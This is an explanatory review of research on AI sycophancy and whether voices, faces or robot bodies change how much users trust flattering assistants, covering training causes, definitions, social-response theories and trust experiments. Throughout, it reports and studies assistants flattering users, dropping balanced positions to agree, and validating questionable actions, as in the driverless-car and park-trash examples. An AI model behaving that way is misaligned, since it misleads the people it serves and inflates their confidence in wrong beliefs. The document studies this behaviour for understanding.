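# Do Embodied Avatars Make People Trust Sycophantic AI Assistants More?

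## Sycophancy, embodiment and trust defined

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts or merits warrant. Researchers have studied it mainly in assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models. Most of these assistants began as text on a screen. Many now speak, some through an avatar, which is a visible character with an animated face or body.

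*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) gives a typical example of an over-agreeable answer. An assistant opens a conversation about driverless cars with a balanced view, saying they have great potential but serious unsolved problems. The user replies that the cars are pretty risky because the technology can fail or get hacked. The assistant answers, "You are absolutely right, and what a thoughtful perspective!" It then adds more reasons for worry, mentions in half a sentence the studies suggesting that removing human error might reduce accidents, and calls the user's caution wise.

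In a text chat, the user can scroll up and see that the assistant has dropped its balanced view. An animated face could speak the same words instead. In *To Embody or Not*, Wang, Quek and colleagues (2025) built such a face, a middle-aged man with a synthetic voice and matching lip movements. The same language model supplied his lines and the replies in a plain text version. If he said "absolutely right" aloud, the sentence would be over before the user could reread it. Because the wording in this example is the same in both versions, any difference in how the user takes it comes from the presentation.

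### Forms of sycophancy

The driverless-car answer combines stance adaptation and complimentary demeanour, which Sun and Wang separate. In stance adaptation, the assistant moves its position towards the user's. Complimentary demeanour is a manner of speaking that conveys praise, warmth and affirmation. An assistant can show either without the other. For example, it can drop its balanced view in a neutral tone, or praise the user's thoughtfulness while holding its position.

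Social sycophancy means affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image, rather than agreeing with a factual claim. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts what the user wrote but still validates the user. The Decoder describes another case from the study, in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors should take their trash home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

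Nobody can look up the right answer to such a question, which makes social sycophancy harder to measure than factual error. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring method), defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, by affirming it or avoiding anything that would challenge it. Face, a notion from the sociologist Erving Goffman, is the value that people derive from their self-image.

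### How training produces it

Developers train an assistant in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on curated pairs of requests and good answers. In the preference stage, people choose the better of two answers to the same request. In the classic version of this stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns from those choices to give answers a numerical reward, and the developer adjusts the assistant towards answers with a higher reward.

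People may prefer an answer because it agrees with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human choices by 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, and no single feature shifted the probability of preference by more than about 6%.

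Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how such a bias affects a model during optimisation. In their idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement with false beliefs increases exactly when it covaries positively with that multiplier across the answers the original model would give. In an invented example, the original model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. With β = 1, training raises the rate of agreement to about 62%. If the original model agreed only 2% of the time, the same reward gap would raise the rate to about 3%, so training adds few agreeing answers when the original model rarely gives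 them.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the user ratings had probably contributed, in combination with the other changes.

Later evidence traces much of sycophancy to stages before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Bhattacharjee,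 Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the human choices. In three datasets, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right, but in one dataset, Chatbot Arena, it reached 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

Human approval can therefore push a model towards sycophancy, but most of the behaviour probably begins elsewhere. This conclusion is firmest for small open models, since Yang and colleagues tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and not the large commercial assistants most people use.

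### Disagreement over the definition

Researchers disagree about which AI behaviours count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they diverged widely when rating 24 specific behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference that a model conveys only through its tone or by avoiding criticism averaged 0.21, close to neutral.

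That gap matters for avatars because they add tone and expression without changing the words. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that smiles, nods, eye contact and vocal modulation reinforce flattery between people, whereas AI sycophancy has mostly been text. A voice and a face restore some of those signals, which are the kind experts are least ready to call "sycophantic".

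Definitions of sycophancy differ most sharply over warmth. *ELEPHANT* includes acknowledgement of a user's feelings in its sycophancy score. *FIGS* (2026), a rival benchmark, objects that this penalises a reply that opens with sympathy and then gives correct, independent advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly count agreement as sycophantic only when the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. A smiling avatar is more sycophantic by definition if warmth counts as sycophancy. If only unwarranted affirmation counts, an experiment can vary the smile separately and test how it affects the user's response.

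The choice of definition also changes which models appear most sycophantic. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval, a benchmark of whether models abandon correct facts under pressure, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model tested, while *ELEPHANT* ranked it the least.

Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that language models should not be called sycophantic, because a sycophant flatters for personal advantage and a model has no interests to advance. They prefer "complacent" as a description of its uncritical agreement. Their objection concerns motive, so it does not affect measurements of the models' output. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise the field for measuring sycophancy without evaluating human perception. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also questions whether people perceive the proposed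 forms of social sycophancy as distinct.

### Levels of embodiment

Embodiment means giving an assistant a visible or physical form. An embodied conversational agent, as *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) uses the term, is a dialogue system with a virtual or physical body, which lets it add gesture, gaze and physical distance to its words. Designers can go a short way in this direction or a long way:

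- a name and a still picture beside the text
- a voice, a weaker and related cue, since the user sees nothing
- an animated face or body on a screen, like the man in Wang and colleagues' study
- a virtual human in virtual reality, such as the character with whom participants talked face to face in *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (2024)
- a robot that shares the room with the user

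These steps do not form a strict scale of human-likeness, since a robot can look much less human than a face on a screen. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) treats human-like appearance and physical embodiment as separate dimensions.

Explanations of how an assistant's body affects users usually involve two reactions, anthropomorphism and social presence. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Social presence is the sense of being in contact with another person or social being, which *Wait for It* (2026) describes as "being with" another agent. Theories of social response to machines offer several explanations for these reactions.

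Most experiments change several cues at once. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants read the text agent's replies but heard the animated man's, so voice and face changed together. The task also differed, since the animated man always discussed survival in a desert and the text agent always discussed survival in a frozen forest. A difference in ratings could come from the voice, the face, the setting or any combination of them.

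Some designs separate the cues. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compares a voice alone with a virtual human, which comes closer to isolating the visible body. *The Effects of Embodiment and Personality Expression on Learning* (2024) compares three versions: dialogue without a body, a body whose personality shows only in its dialogue, and a body with expressive animation. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that lets researchers add a visible avatar to the audio of an existing commercial voice assistant.

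### Trust and reliance

Reported trust is what people say on questionnaires about an assistant's competence, honesty or care. Reliance is whether they follow, check or ignore its advice. The two can differ. A patient may rate a medical chatbot six out of seven for trustworthiness and still look up the dose it suggested, while a hurried student may have a low opinion of a chatbot and copy its answer anyway. Overreliance is following advice when it is wrong.

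Wang and colleagues' task could have yielded measures of both reported trust and reliance. Participants first ranked the survival items alone, then discussed them with the agent and submitted an answer. A measure of reliance would track how far the second ranking moved towards the agent's advice. The study's listed measures are ratings, open-ended comments and statistics such as message length, so it provides evidence about reported trust but not about reliance.

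Reported trust includes competence-based trust (the belief that the assistant knows what it is talking about), moral trust (the belief that it is honest) and affective trust (the feeling that it is friendly or cares). Wang and colleagues' questionnaire measures similar things with separate scales for competence ("intelligent", "expert"), character ("sincere", "truthful") and sociability ("friendly", "likable"). Sycophancy could easily raise one kind of trust and lower another, because praise may make an assistant more likable and its agreement less believable. A single average for "trust" would hide these opposite changes. The effect of sycophancy on trust depends largely on perceived authenticity, the degree to which the assistant seems sincere rather than pretending in order to please.

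### Amplification and backfire

Suppose an experiment finds that people trust a sycophantic avatar more than an honest text assistant. The result could come from the sycophancy, from the avatar or from both, and it would not reveal whether the avatar changes the effect of the sycophancy. For that, researchers need four conditions and a difference of differences:

(avatar sycophantic − avatar honest) − (text sycophantic − text honest)

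Statisticians call this quantity an interaction. A positive value means amplification, in which sycophancy adds more trust with an avatar than without one. A negative value means backfire, in which sycophancy adds less trust with an avatar than without one, or reduces trust more.

In an invented example, average trust on a 7-point scale is 4.0 for honest text, 4.4 for sycophantic text and 4.3 for an honest avatar. Sycophancy therefore raises trust by 0.4 points in text. The fourth rating, for a sycophantic avatar, would show whether sycophancy raises trust more with an avatar than in text.

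| Sycophantic avatar | Effect of sycophancy with the avatar | Interaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | +0.4 | 0 | no interaction |
| 5.1 | +0.8 | +0.4 | amplification |
| 4.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | backfire |

If the sycophantic avatar scores 4.7, the avatar has not changed the effect of sycophancy on trust. The avatar adds its usual 0.3 points and sycophancy adds its usual 0.4, which still makes the sycophantic avatar the most trusted of the four assistants. That extra trust can do harm even without amplification, if people place it in answers that do not deserve it. Even in the backfire row, the sycophantic avatar scores higher than the honest text assistant.

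Interactions are also hard to detect. The formula combines four averages, each with its own sampling error, and its standard error is twice that of the overall effect of sycophancy in the same experiment. Sun and Wang's experiment, which crossed stance with demeanour in text, had 224 participants. If a sample of that size were split evenly into four groups and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the interaction's 95% margin of error would be about 0.63 points. Such an experiment could easily miss the 0.4-point amplification in the table, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that an avatar makes no difference.

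The same comparison applies to outcomes other than trust ratings, and three questions need separate answers: whether people trust a sycophantic assistant more when it speaks through an avatar, whether it persuades them more, and whether they notice the sycophancy less often. Because the assistant already agrees with them, persuasion would show mainly as greater certainty, such as a stronger conviction of being in the right after a quarrel.

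## What theories of social response to machines predict

Most theories of how people respond to machines predate language-model assistants. Researchers developed them to explain why people are polite to computers or believe websites, so any prediction about a sycophantic avatar is an inference from them. Several imply that an avatar would increase trust in a sycophantic assistant, some that it would reduce trust, and some that it would have no effect.

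### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University ran experiments in which people treated computers much as they treat each other. Researchers call the theory "computers are social actors", or CASA. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) reviews the main findings. Participants rated a computer more favourably when the experimenters called it a teammate. They judged a machine with a female voice more expert on love and relationships, and one with a male voice more knowledgeable about computers. They also preferred computers that flattered them.

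Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation for why people respond socially to machines. For most of human history, only living creatures, mainly other people, produced rich social behaviour, so the brain reacts to such behaviour quickly and automatically and has no separate reaction for machines. People know that a computer is not a person but follow the social script anyway. This happens only if the machine gives enough social cues and the user sees it as the source of the message rather than as a channel for someone else.

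An avatar meets both conditions more fully than text does, because its voice and face add cues and the character appears to be the one speaking. If people react to a machine's flattery as they would to a person's, praise should work better the more it seems to come from a person, so an avatar should amplify its effect.

The theory is also compatible with no interaction between embodiment and sycophancy. Gambino and colleagues point out that nobody has defined how many cues are enough to trigger a social response, and participants in early studies responded socially to desktop computers with simple text or voice output. A chatbot that writes fluent, warm sentences may pass that threshold, in which case a face would add little. One experiment in their review suggests a gradual effect instead, since ratings of a character's competence and trustworthiness rose steadily with its human-likeness,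 but this is an effect on trust in general rather than an interaction.

Reeves and Nass expected everyone to respond socially to computers automatically, whatever their experience with technology. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating one of the founding experiments. A computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. In the original 1994 study, the 20 people compared gave higher ratings when they answered on the computer they were rating (5.6 against 4.5), much as people judge an interviewer more kindly when that interviewer is the one asking. Heyselaar's 132 participants gave an average rating of 5.7 on either machine. Some may have assumed that the two machines shared data, which would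 have made them polite to both. Heyselaar favors the explanation that people respond socially to technology only while it is new to them. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, similarly reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while those aged 43 to 51 still do.

The computer in that experiment had no face or voice and never called itself "I", so the lack of politeness toward it is weak evidence about how people would respond to a talking avatar. The result does suggest that any amplification from a face could fade as faces become common.

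Gambino and colleagues propose a revision that fits this pattern, in which people learn separate scripts for machines and apply those just as mindlessly. An avatar's effect then depends on which script the user applies. Someone who has learned that chatbots praise every question may discount the praise whether or not it comes from a smiling avatar. Someone who has a script for chatbots but has never spoken to an animated one may fall back on the script for people.

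### Social presence and anthropomorphism

Social presence could amplify the effect of sycophancy more directly. Approval from someone who seems to be in the room may matter more than the same approval on a screen, and contradicting that person may feel ruder.

Two meta-analyses support parts of this argument. Xu et al. (2023) found that social cues in robots had small effects overall, but that facial and movement cues had medium to large effects on social presence and trust. *Automated social presence in artificial agents* (Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues, 2026) combined 165 studies with 54,917 participants and found that social presence was associated with greater customer satisfaction, engagement and loyalty. These associations weakened in emotionally charged and long-term encounters. People often seek validation in such encounters, for example after a quarrel or from a companion app they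 have used for months, so the argument from presence is weaker for social sycophancy than for a short exchange with a shop assistant.

The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism addresses which users will see a person in the machine. According to Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, people are more likely to attribute human traits to something when three things are true:

- Knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply. Eyes or a voice can be enough to prompt it.
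- They want to understand and predict what the thing will do.
- They want social contact.

An avatar's face and voice act on the first of these factors. The other two depend mostly on the user, so the theory predicts that an avatar will have more influence on people who are lonely or find the assistant's behaviour hard to explain than on people who are socially content and understand how it works. An average across all users could hide a large effect in a lonely minority.

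A user who attributes a mind to an avatar may still doubt its sincerity. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) describes a robot with humanlike eyes that moves away when a person approaches. The person might conclude that the robot is frightened, or that it is politely making way. Both conclusions treat the robot as human, but they lead to different judgements of it. Similarly, a user who hears an avatar say "You are absolutely right" might take it for an honest opinion or for an attempt to please. A user who anthropomorphises the avatar may well attribute interests to it, even if the model has none. The three-factor theory thus supports the prediction that users will react more strongly to praise from an avatar, but it does not establish that their reaction will be favourable.

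Phillips and de Visser also describe how an avatar's looks shape what users believe at the start, and how its behaviour gradually reinforces or corrects those beliefs. If it agrees with everything for a month, users may see it very differently than they did in the first ten minutes, which is as long as many experiments last.

### Interface heuristics

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) explains how features of a medium affect credibility apart from the content. A feature conveys a cue, the cue triggers a heuristic (a rule of thumb for judging quickly), and the heuristic leads to a judgement of quality. MAIN stands for the four kinds of feature: modality, agency, interactivity and navigability. An avatar alters both modality (text, sound or video) and agency (who or what seems to be the source).

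Some of the heuristics would increase trust in a sycophantic avatar. People tend to trust what they can see over what they only read about, which Sundar calls the realism heuristic. An animated character can also trigger a social presence heuristic, a helper heuristic (it seems to be there to assist) and, if it presents itself as a specialist, an authority heuristic.

Some mental shortcuts, or heuristics, would make people trust an assistant with an avatar less. In an experiment that Sundar describes, people rated the same news stories higher in quality when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. Sundar attributes this to a machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine is objective and free of ideological bias. A humanlike interface weakens that assumption. Flashy features can also trigger a "bells-and-whistles" heuristic, in which users suspect that the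 features have little substance behind them.

Sundar expects the balance between the machine and social presence heuristics to depend on the content. Looking like a machine helps with objective matters such as choosing news, while social presence may help with emotional ones. Applied to sycophancy, this implies that an avatar should make "You did what's right for you" more convincing after a quarrel than the same words in a plain text box, but could make agreement with a mistaken claim about interest rates less convincing. An experiment could test this prediction, but only if it used both kinds of question.

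Heuristics can also affect whether users notice sycophancy. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) summarises the elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory of persuasion with two routes. People think about the arguments on the central route, but when they lack the motivation or ability to think hard, they take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues such as the speaker's attractiveness. Du and colleagues apply a similar distinction to sycophancy and expect users to question unwarranted praise mainly when they process it carefully. An avatar adds surface cues, and Sundar notes that a presentation that engages several senses can leave people too distracted to evaluate the content. Sycophancy would then be harder to notice with an avatar even if trust ratings stayed the same.

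### Persuasion knowledge and violated expectations

The main theoretical case for backfire comes from research on advertising and sales. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model concerns how people cope with attempts to influence them. As Vonschallen and colleagues describe it, people draw on what they know about the topic, the persuader and persuasion tactics. They learn, for example, that a salesman who compliments their taste may be doing so to make a sale.

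A single friendly cue can pass for good manners. But when an assistant agrees, praises the user's insight, smiles and speaks in a warm voice all at once, users may see the combination as a tactic. Each further cue would then backfire. Sun and Wang found this kind of interaction between agreement and praise in text, in ratings of perceived authenticity.

To suspect flattery, users need someone to suspect, which could be the character itself or the company behind it. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, raised this issue by giving people an identical interaction and telling some that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers. A user who thinks of the avatar as the speaker may see no motive for flattery, while one who thinks of a developer that earns money from repeat visits can see an obvious motive. A convincing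 face could therefore lower suspicion by drawing attention away from the developer.

The communication researcher Judee Burgoon first developed expectancy violation theory to explain reactions to personal space. According to the theory, people notice when a partner behaves unexpectedly, and they judge that behaviour more favourably or more harshly than they would have judged expected behaviour. A humanlike avatar probably raises expectations. People know that even good friends sometimes disagree with them, so an avatar that never disagrees may seem stranger than a text box that never does. The theory also allows for the opposite result, because unexpectedly kind treatment can be a pleasant surprise.

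The uncanny valley is often cited as a reason for avatars to fail. The roboticist Masahiro Mori hypothesized that people warm to a figure as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human and they find it eerie. Experiments on faces and voices have measured such effects. An eerie face should lower trust in both an honest avatar and a sycophantic one, and if it lowers both by the same amount, the interaction is zero. Backfire would follow only if eeriness made praise in particular harder to believe. Du and colleagues suggest such a link when they write that overly humanlike displays can appear insincere.

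### Agreement as evidence

It is also possible that only the content of the validation matters. People want to think well of themselves and readily accept praise that helps them do so. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer even when they recognised the flattery as insincere or inaccurate. If that holds generally, it weakens the case for a backfire effect, because recognising flattery would not protect users from it.

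*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that sycophancy can mislead a user who has no weakness for praise. The paper models the user as a perfect Bayesian reasoner, who revises every belief exactly as probability theory requires. After seeing initial data d₀, the user gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀) and draws one hypothesis, h*, from those probabilities. The user then tells the chatbot about h* and asks for more evidence.

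An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and returns an example from the real world. Over many rounds, the user comes to favour whichever hypothesis best predicts such examples. A sycophantic chatbot instead returns an example from p(d | h*), the examples one would expect if the user were right. The user takes it for independent evidence and updates as before. Averaged over the hypotheses the user might pick and the examples the chatbot might return, the new probability of h is

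Σ_d [ p(d | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ_h′ p(d | h′) p(h′ | d₀) ] × Σ_h* p(d | h*) p(h* | d₀)

The final sum equals the denominator inside the brackets, so the two cancel. The remaining terms add up to p(h | d₀), the probability before the conversation, so on average the user has learned nothing.

Each user still becomes more confident, because every new example fits h*, the hypothesis they picked. Suppose 100 people choose between two hypotheses and 60 pick the true one. After many rounds with a sycophantic chatbot, nearly all 100 are certain, but still only 60 are right.

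Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. In each of three rounds they stated a rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and between rounds OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming assistant might offer 8, 10, 12, and a disconfirming one might offer 2, 8, 14.

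Among participants given sequences chosen at random from even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using the default assistant and 8.4% of those whose assistant was instructed to confirm their guesses. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default assistant and 9.5 with the confirming one, but fell by 56.8 with random sequences. The evidence about confidence is more consistent than the evidence about discovery. The predicted gap in discovery between confirming and disconfirming assistants (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. However, more people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random condition than in the confirming one.

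Another version of the assistant praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to give, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Praise therefore did not push discovery below the default rate, which fits the paper's explanation that the harm comes from the selection of examples. The experiment took place in text, so the mechanism doesn't require a face or a voice. A face could still matter by affecting whether users believe the assistant's evidence is independent, as the analysis assumes they do.

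### Trust and suspicion in one model

A small model, invented here for illustration, compares that assumption with the other theories. A user is 60% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question (odds of 1.5 to 1). The user believes that the assistant forms its view independently and is right with probability r. If the assistant agrees, the user's odds are multiplied by r/(1 − r), by Bayes' rule.

With r = 0.7 for a text assistant, the odds rise to 3.5 and the user becomes 78% sure. If a face makes the assistant seem more competent and raises r to 0.8, the same agreement makes the user 86% sure. But if the assistant agrees with everyone, its agreement carries no information, and the user should still be only 60% sure. In that case, the face increases the user's error from 18 percentage points to 26.

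Now let the user suspect, with probability s, that the assistant would have agreed regardless. The multiplier becomes

[s + (1 − s)r] / [s + (1 − s)(1 − r)]

| Assistant | r | s | Multiplier | User's belief after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no suspicion | 0.7 | 0 | 2.33 | 78% |
| Face, no suspicion | 0.8 | 0 | 4.00 | 86% |
| Face, slight suspicion | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.33 | 78% |
| Face, strong suspicion | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 69% |
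| Either, certain it always agrees | any | 1 | 1.00 | 60% |

In this example, a suspicion of only 20% cancels the whole gain from the face. At 50%, the user ends up closer to the warranted figure than they would with text they didn't suspect.

The question is then whether a face raises r or s more. Realism, authority and perceived competence would raise r. Persuasion knowledge would raise s, while a face that seems sincere could lower it. If only the content of the agreement matters, a face changes neither. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger, because none of these accounts gives a size for either change and several allow changes in both directions. The answer may also differ between lonely and sceptical users, or between the first conversation and the fiftieth. The model also leaves out the pleasure of praise, which may influence people even when s is 1.

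Having the assistant disagree could distinguish the two changes. Disagreement rules out an assistant that always agrees, so it multiplies the odds by (1 − r)/r whatever the value of s. With r = 0.7, it lowers the user's belief from 60% to 39%, and with r = 0.8, to 27%. If a face makes the assistant seem more competent, both its agreement and its disagreement should move people further. If the face only arouses suspicion, the assistant's agreement should move people less, but its disagreement should have the same effect as before.

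## Experiments on whether a voice, face or body raises trust

In most experiments on avatars, researchers give two groups similar advice, one as text and one from a talking face, and compare how much each group trusts it. The assistant is not made to flatter either group, so these experiments measure the effect of the avatar alone and cannot show whether sycophancy changes that effect. They do address a question that theory left open, which is how much more competent a face makes an assistant seem.

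### Pooled results

Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism*, combined experiments that compared computer interfaces with and without a humanlike character. They reviewed 46 studies informally and pooled 25 statistically. Adding a face explained only about 2.5% of the variance in results.

That figure is easier to interpret as a difference between two groups. The corresponding correlation, r, is √0.025, or about 0.16. If the groups are the same size, the difference between their averages in standard deviations is

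d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.32

On a 7-point trust scale with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the face would raise the average rating by slightly less than 0.4 points. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the face would give the higher rating about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the face made no difference.

Yee and colleagues found significantly larger effects on questionnaires and interviews than on behaviour such as task performance and memory, so the average of 0.4 points is probably too low for ratings and too high for behaviour. However, task performance and memory don't measure reliance. A student might remember no more from an animated tutor than from a page of text and still be more willing to follow the tutor's advice.

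Adding a character also had a larger effect than animating it more realistically, so a simple cartoon face may provide much of the benefit of an expensive one. This may not be true of robots, since Xu and colleagues found larger effects of facial and movement cues in their meta-analysis.

An effect of 0.32 standard deviations is easy to miss in a single experiment. Researchers comparing two separate groups need about 150 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Many of the experiments below are much smaller.

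### Machines compared with people

A human partner has a real face and voice. The more people trust a human over an equally capable machine, the more trust the machine might gain by seeming human.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. In each, people dealt with either a human or a machine that performed equally well. The table gives average differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. A negative number means the machine scored lower.

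| Outcome | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural trust, such as reliance under uncertainty | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Reported trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |

People rated the machines as less likeable and less competent than other people, but relied on them about as much. The evidence for equal reliance is strong, because in a Bayesian analysis the data on behavioural trust were about 13 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. For reported trust the ratio was only about 3, so a small difference is still possible. Results for reported trust also varied greatly between studies, so in some situations people may trust a machine much less than a person, or more.

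Appearance explained part of the gap in ratings. When the human and the machine looked different, the machine scored 0.61 standard deviations lower on competence and 0.54 lower on likeability. When their appearances matched, the gaps shrank to 0.17 and 0.06, and neither was statistically significant. This fits the idea that looking human makes a machine seem more capable, but it does not show that a face is necessary, because a human and a machine can also match when both communicate by typed messages.

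A body did not automatically help either. People rated physical machines 0.67 standard deviations below humans on competence, compared with 0.23 for virtual machines. People may expect more of a machine that can move around a room, or the physical machines in these studies may have been clumsier.

Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, a marketing paper covering 327 studies with 281,954 respondents. Customers tended to judge robots, chatbots and algorithms less favourably than human staff, but chose them or bought from them about as often. Social presence clearly helped only one of the three types, and could be irrelevant or harmful for the others. Machine characteristics, such as speed and consistency, could help all three. This supports Sundar's machine heuristic, which implies that making an assistant look human can remove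 a reason to trust it.

These comparisons suggest that adding a face can increase reliance on good advice only slightly. They do not rule out a larger increase, since an avatar could combine a machine's reputation for objectivity with a person's warmth and earn more trust than either.

### Following an agent's advice

Some experiments measure reliance by letting people revise their answers. In *The impact of anthropomorphic interfaces on influence understanding, and credibility*, Bengtsson, Burgoon and colleagues (1999) assigned 70 people to one of five computer partners or to a human. Participants ranked items by their value for surviving in a desert, discussed the problem with their partner and ranked them again. The researchers used the two rankings to measure the partner's influence and the quality of the decision.

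For example, a participant might rank a mirror eighth while the partner argues that it should be second. If the participant then moves it to fourth, they have moved it four of the six places toward the partner's ranking. The quality of the decision depends instead on how close the new ranking is to that of survival experts.

In *Testing the Interactivity Model*, Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues varied several features of an interface, including the richness of the channel and whether the partner's replies depended on what the participant had said. Interfaces that made people feel more involved led them to see their partner as more credible and attractive. People who saw their partner more favourably were also more influenced and made better decisions. The link between credibility and influence is a correlation, so some participants may have rated their partner as credible because they found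 the partner's arguments convincing, whatever the interface.

Kulms and Kopp (2019), in *More Human-Likeness, More Trust?*, measured both how much people said they trusted an agent and whether they followed its advice. Participants worked towards a shared goal with an agent presented as a computer, a virtual character or a human, which gave them advice of varying quality. They gave more humanlike agents higher trust ratings, but only the quality of the advice affected whether they followed it.

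Part of such a gap between ratings and behaviour could be a matter of measurement. A questionnaire averages several answers, while a single decision is noisier, and noise makes a standardised effect look smaller:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not noise. If a face had a true effect of 0.32 standard deviations on both outcomes, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.9 would show an effect of about 0.30, while a single decision with a reliability of 0.3 would show only about 0.18. Participants may also guess that the researchers expect them to like the face, and answer accordingly. Noise is unlikely to fully explain the result of Kulms and Kopp's experiment, because the same measure of behaviour did detect differences in advice quality.

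The usual measure of influence also fails when the assistant is sycophantic. If a participant ranks the mirror eighth and the assistant says that is exactly right, the ranking does not change, so the measured influence is zero even if the participant relied completely on the agreement and stopped thinking about the problem. Evidence that faces do not increase advice-taking therefore does not show whether they make agreement more reassuring.

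### Trust after errors

A face might matter more once an assistant has made mistakes. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. The advice gradually became less reliable. Trust broke down more slowly with the more humanlike agents, which the researchers call trust resilience. The effect was stronger when participants were more uncertain.

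Trust resilience could be important for sycophancy because users often discover sycophancy only after acting on a bad answer. Suppose an assistant praises someone's business plan, and a bank then tells them the figures make no sense. Their trust in the assistant should fall, but if an avatar slows that fall, they may ask the assistant about their next plan too. An experiment that measures trust once, after ten minutes of plausible advice, would not detect this effect.

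The same research gives a reason to doubt that the effect is large today. When the agents used humanlike ways of repairing trust, the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human largely disappeared. Text assistants now apologise fluently when a user points out a mistake, so trust in them may already have much of the resilience that a face once provided.

The reason for the assistant's errors also matters. In these experiments its advice simply got worse, but a user who realises that an assistant praised a bad plan to please them may doubt its honesty as well as its competence, and might forgive the avatar less readily.

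### Robots and characters on a screen

People sometimes rate physical robots higher than characters on a screen. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises an experiment in which people talked about basic health habits with a robot or a software agent. They interacted much more with the robot and gave it the highest ratings for traits such as trustworthiness and competence. Some participants had expected a real robot and were disappointed to meet a software agent, which may have lowered the agent's ratings.

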